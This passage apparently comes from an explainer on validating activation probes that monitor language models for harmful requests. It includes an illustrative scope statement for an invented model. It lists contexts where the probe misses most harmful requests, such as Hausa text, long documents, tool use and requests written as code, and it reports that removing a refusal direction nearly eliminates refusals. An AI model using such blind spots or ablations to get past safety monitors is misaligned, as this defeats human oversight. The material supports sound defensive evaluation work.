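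Developers can't test a context that nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how much performance they might lose in one. Checkervarty trained each probe on every kind of conversation except one, then tested it on the missing kind. On real conversations, the reduced training set gave 95% of the full set's improvement for high-stakes situations, 76% for harmful replies and 51% for instruction following. A developer can do the same with each listed context in turn. The average loss is a fair estimate of the loss in an unforeseen context if that context is no more unusual than those on the list. Attackers look for unusual contexts, so the estimate is too optimistic for the ones they find.

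The deployed system can also check whether a request falls inside the tested range. Length, language and the presence of tools take little compute to detect, and the system can send any request outside the range to a slower classifier, regardless of the probe's score.

### A model scope statement

The statement below shows how a developer might write all this down. The model (Tern-9B), the finding and the figures are invented. Each context has two AUC scores, one for the original probe and one for a new probe trained in that context. If only the original probe scores badly, a better probe would help, but if both do, the signal has probably weakened.

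At layer 20 of Tern-9B, a direction at the last token of the user's message separates harmful from harmless requests. Removing it cuts refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 7%. Adding it at its average strength raises refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 88%. Both results come from single English requests of up to 500 tokens in the standard chat template.

Permitted use: flagging requests for review by a second model. The alarm threshold gives 5% false alarms on English chat.

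| Context | AUC, original probe | AUC, probe trained there | Harmful requests missed | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat, up to 500 tokens | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5% | Yes |
| The same requests reworded | 0.98 | 0.99 | 9% | Yes |
| Portuguese | 0.97 | 0.98 | 15% | Yes |
| Hausa | 0.66 | 0.81 | 90% | No |
| 50,000 tokens of documents after the request | 0.70 | 0.96 | 88% | No |
| Ten tools described in JSON | 0.86 | 0.95 | 55% | No |
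| Persona framing | 0.97 | 0.98 | 14% | Yes |
| Request written as code | 0.57 | 0.64 | 93% | No |

The original probe covers a context if its AUC is within 0.02 of the new probe's and it misses no more than 15% of harmful requests. Retraining on five fresh samples of English prompts changed the AUC by up to 0.02, the same size as the margin in this rule.

Checks for artefacts:

- Directions from the five samples had cosine similarities of at least 0.93.
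- A second way of fitting the probe gave the same verdict in all eight contexts.
- Every harmful request had a harmless partner with the same framing and the same final token.
- Random directions of the same length changed refusal rates by no more than 2 points.
- The tests correctly rejected a decoy probe, trained on data in which only the harmful requests ended with a full stop.

Uses not supported:

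- Editing. Adding the direction restored refusals when the model had tools, but the model then also refused 34% of harmless requests.
- Predicting which requests the model will refuse. The team did not test this.
- Any claim about which neurons or heads write the signal. The team compared directions, not circuits.

Contexts left out:

- conversations of more than one turn
- reasoning mode
- languages other than English, Portuguese and Hausa
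- lengths between 500 and 50,000 tokens
- combinations of the contexts in the table, such as Portuguese with tools
- messages with typos
- images and retrieved web pages
- attackers who know about the probe

Expiry: this statement lapses when the model's weights, chat template or system prompt change.
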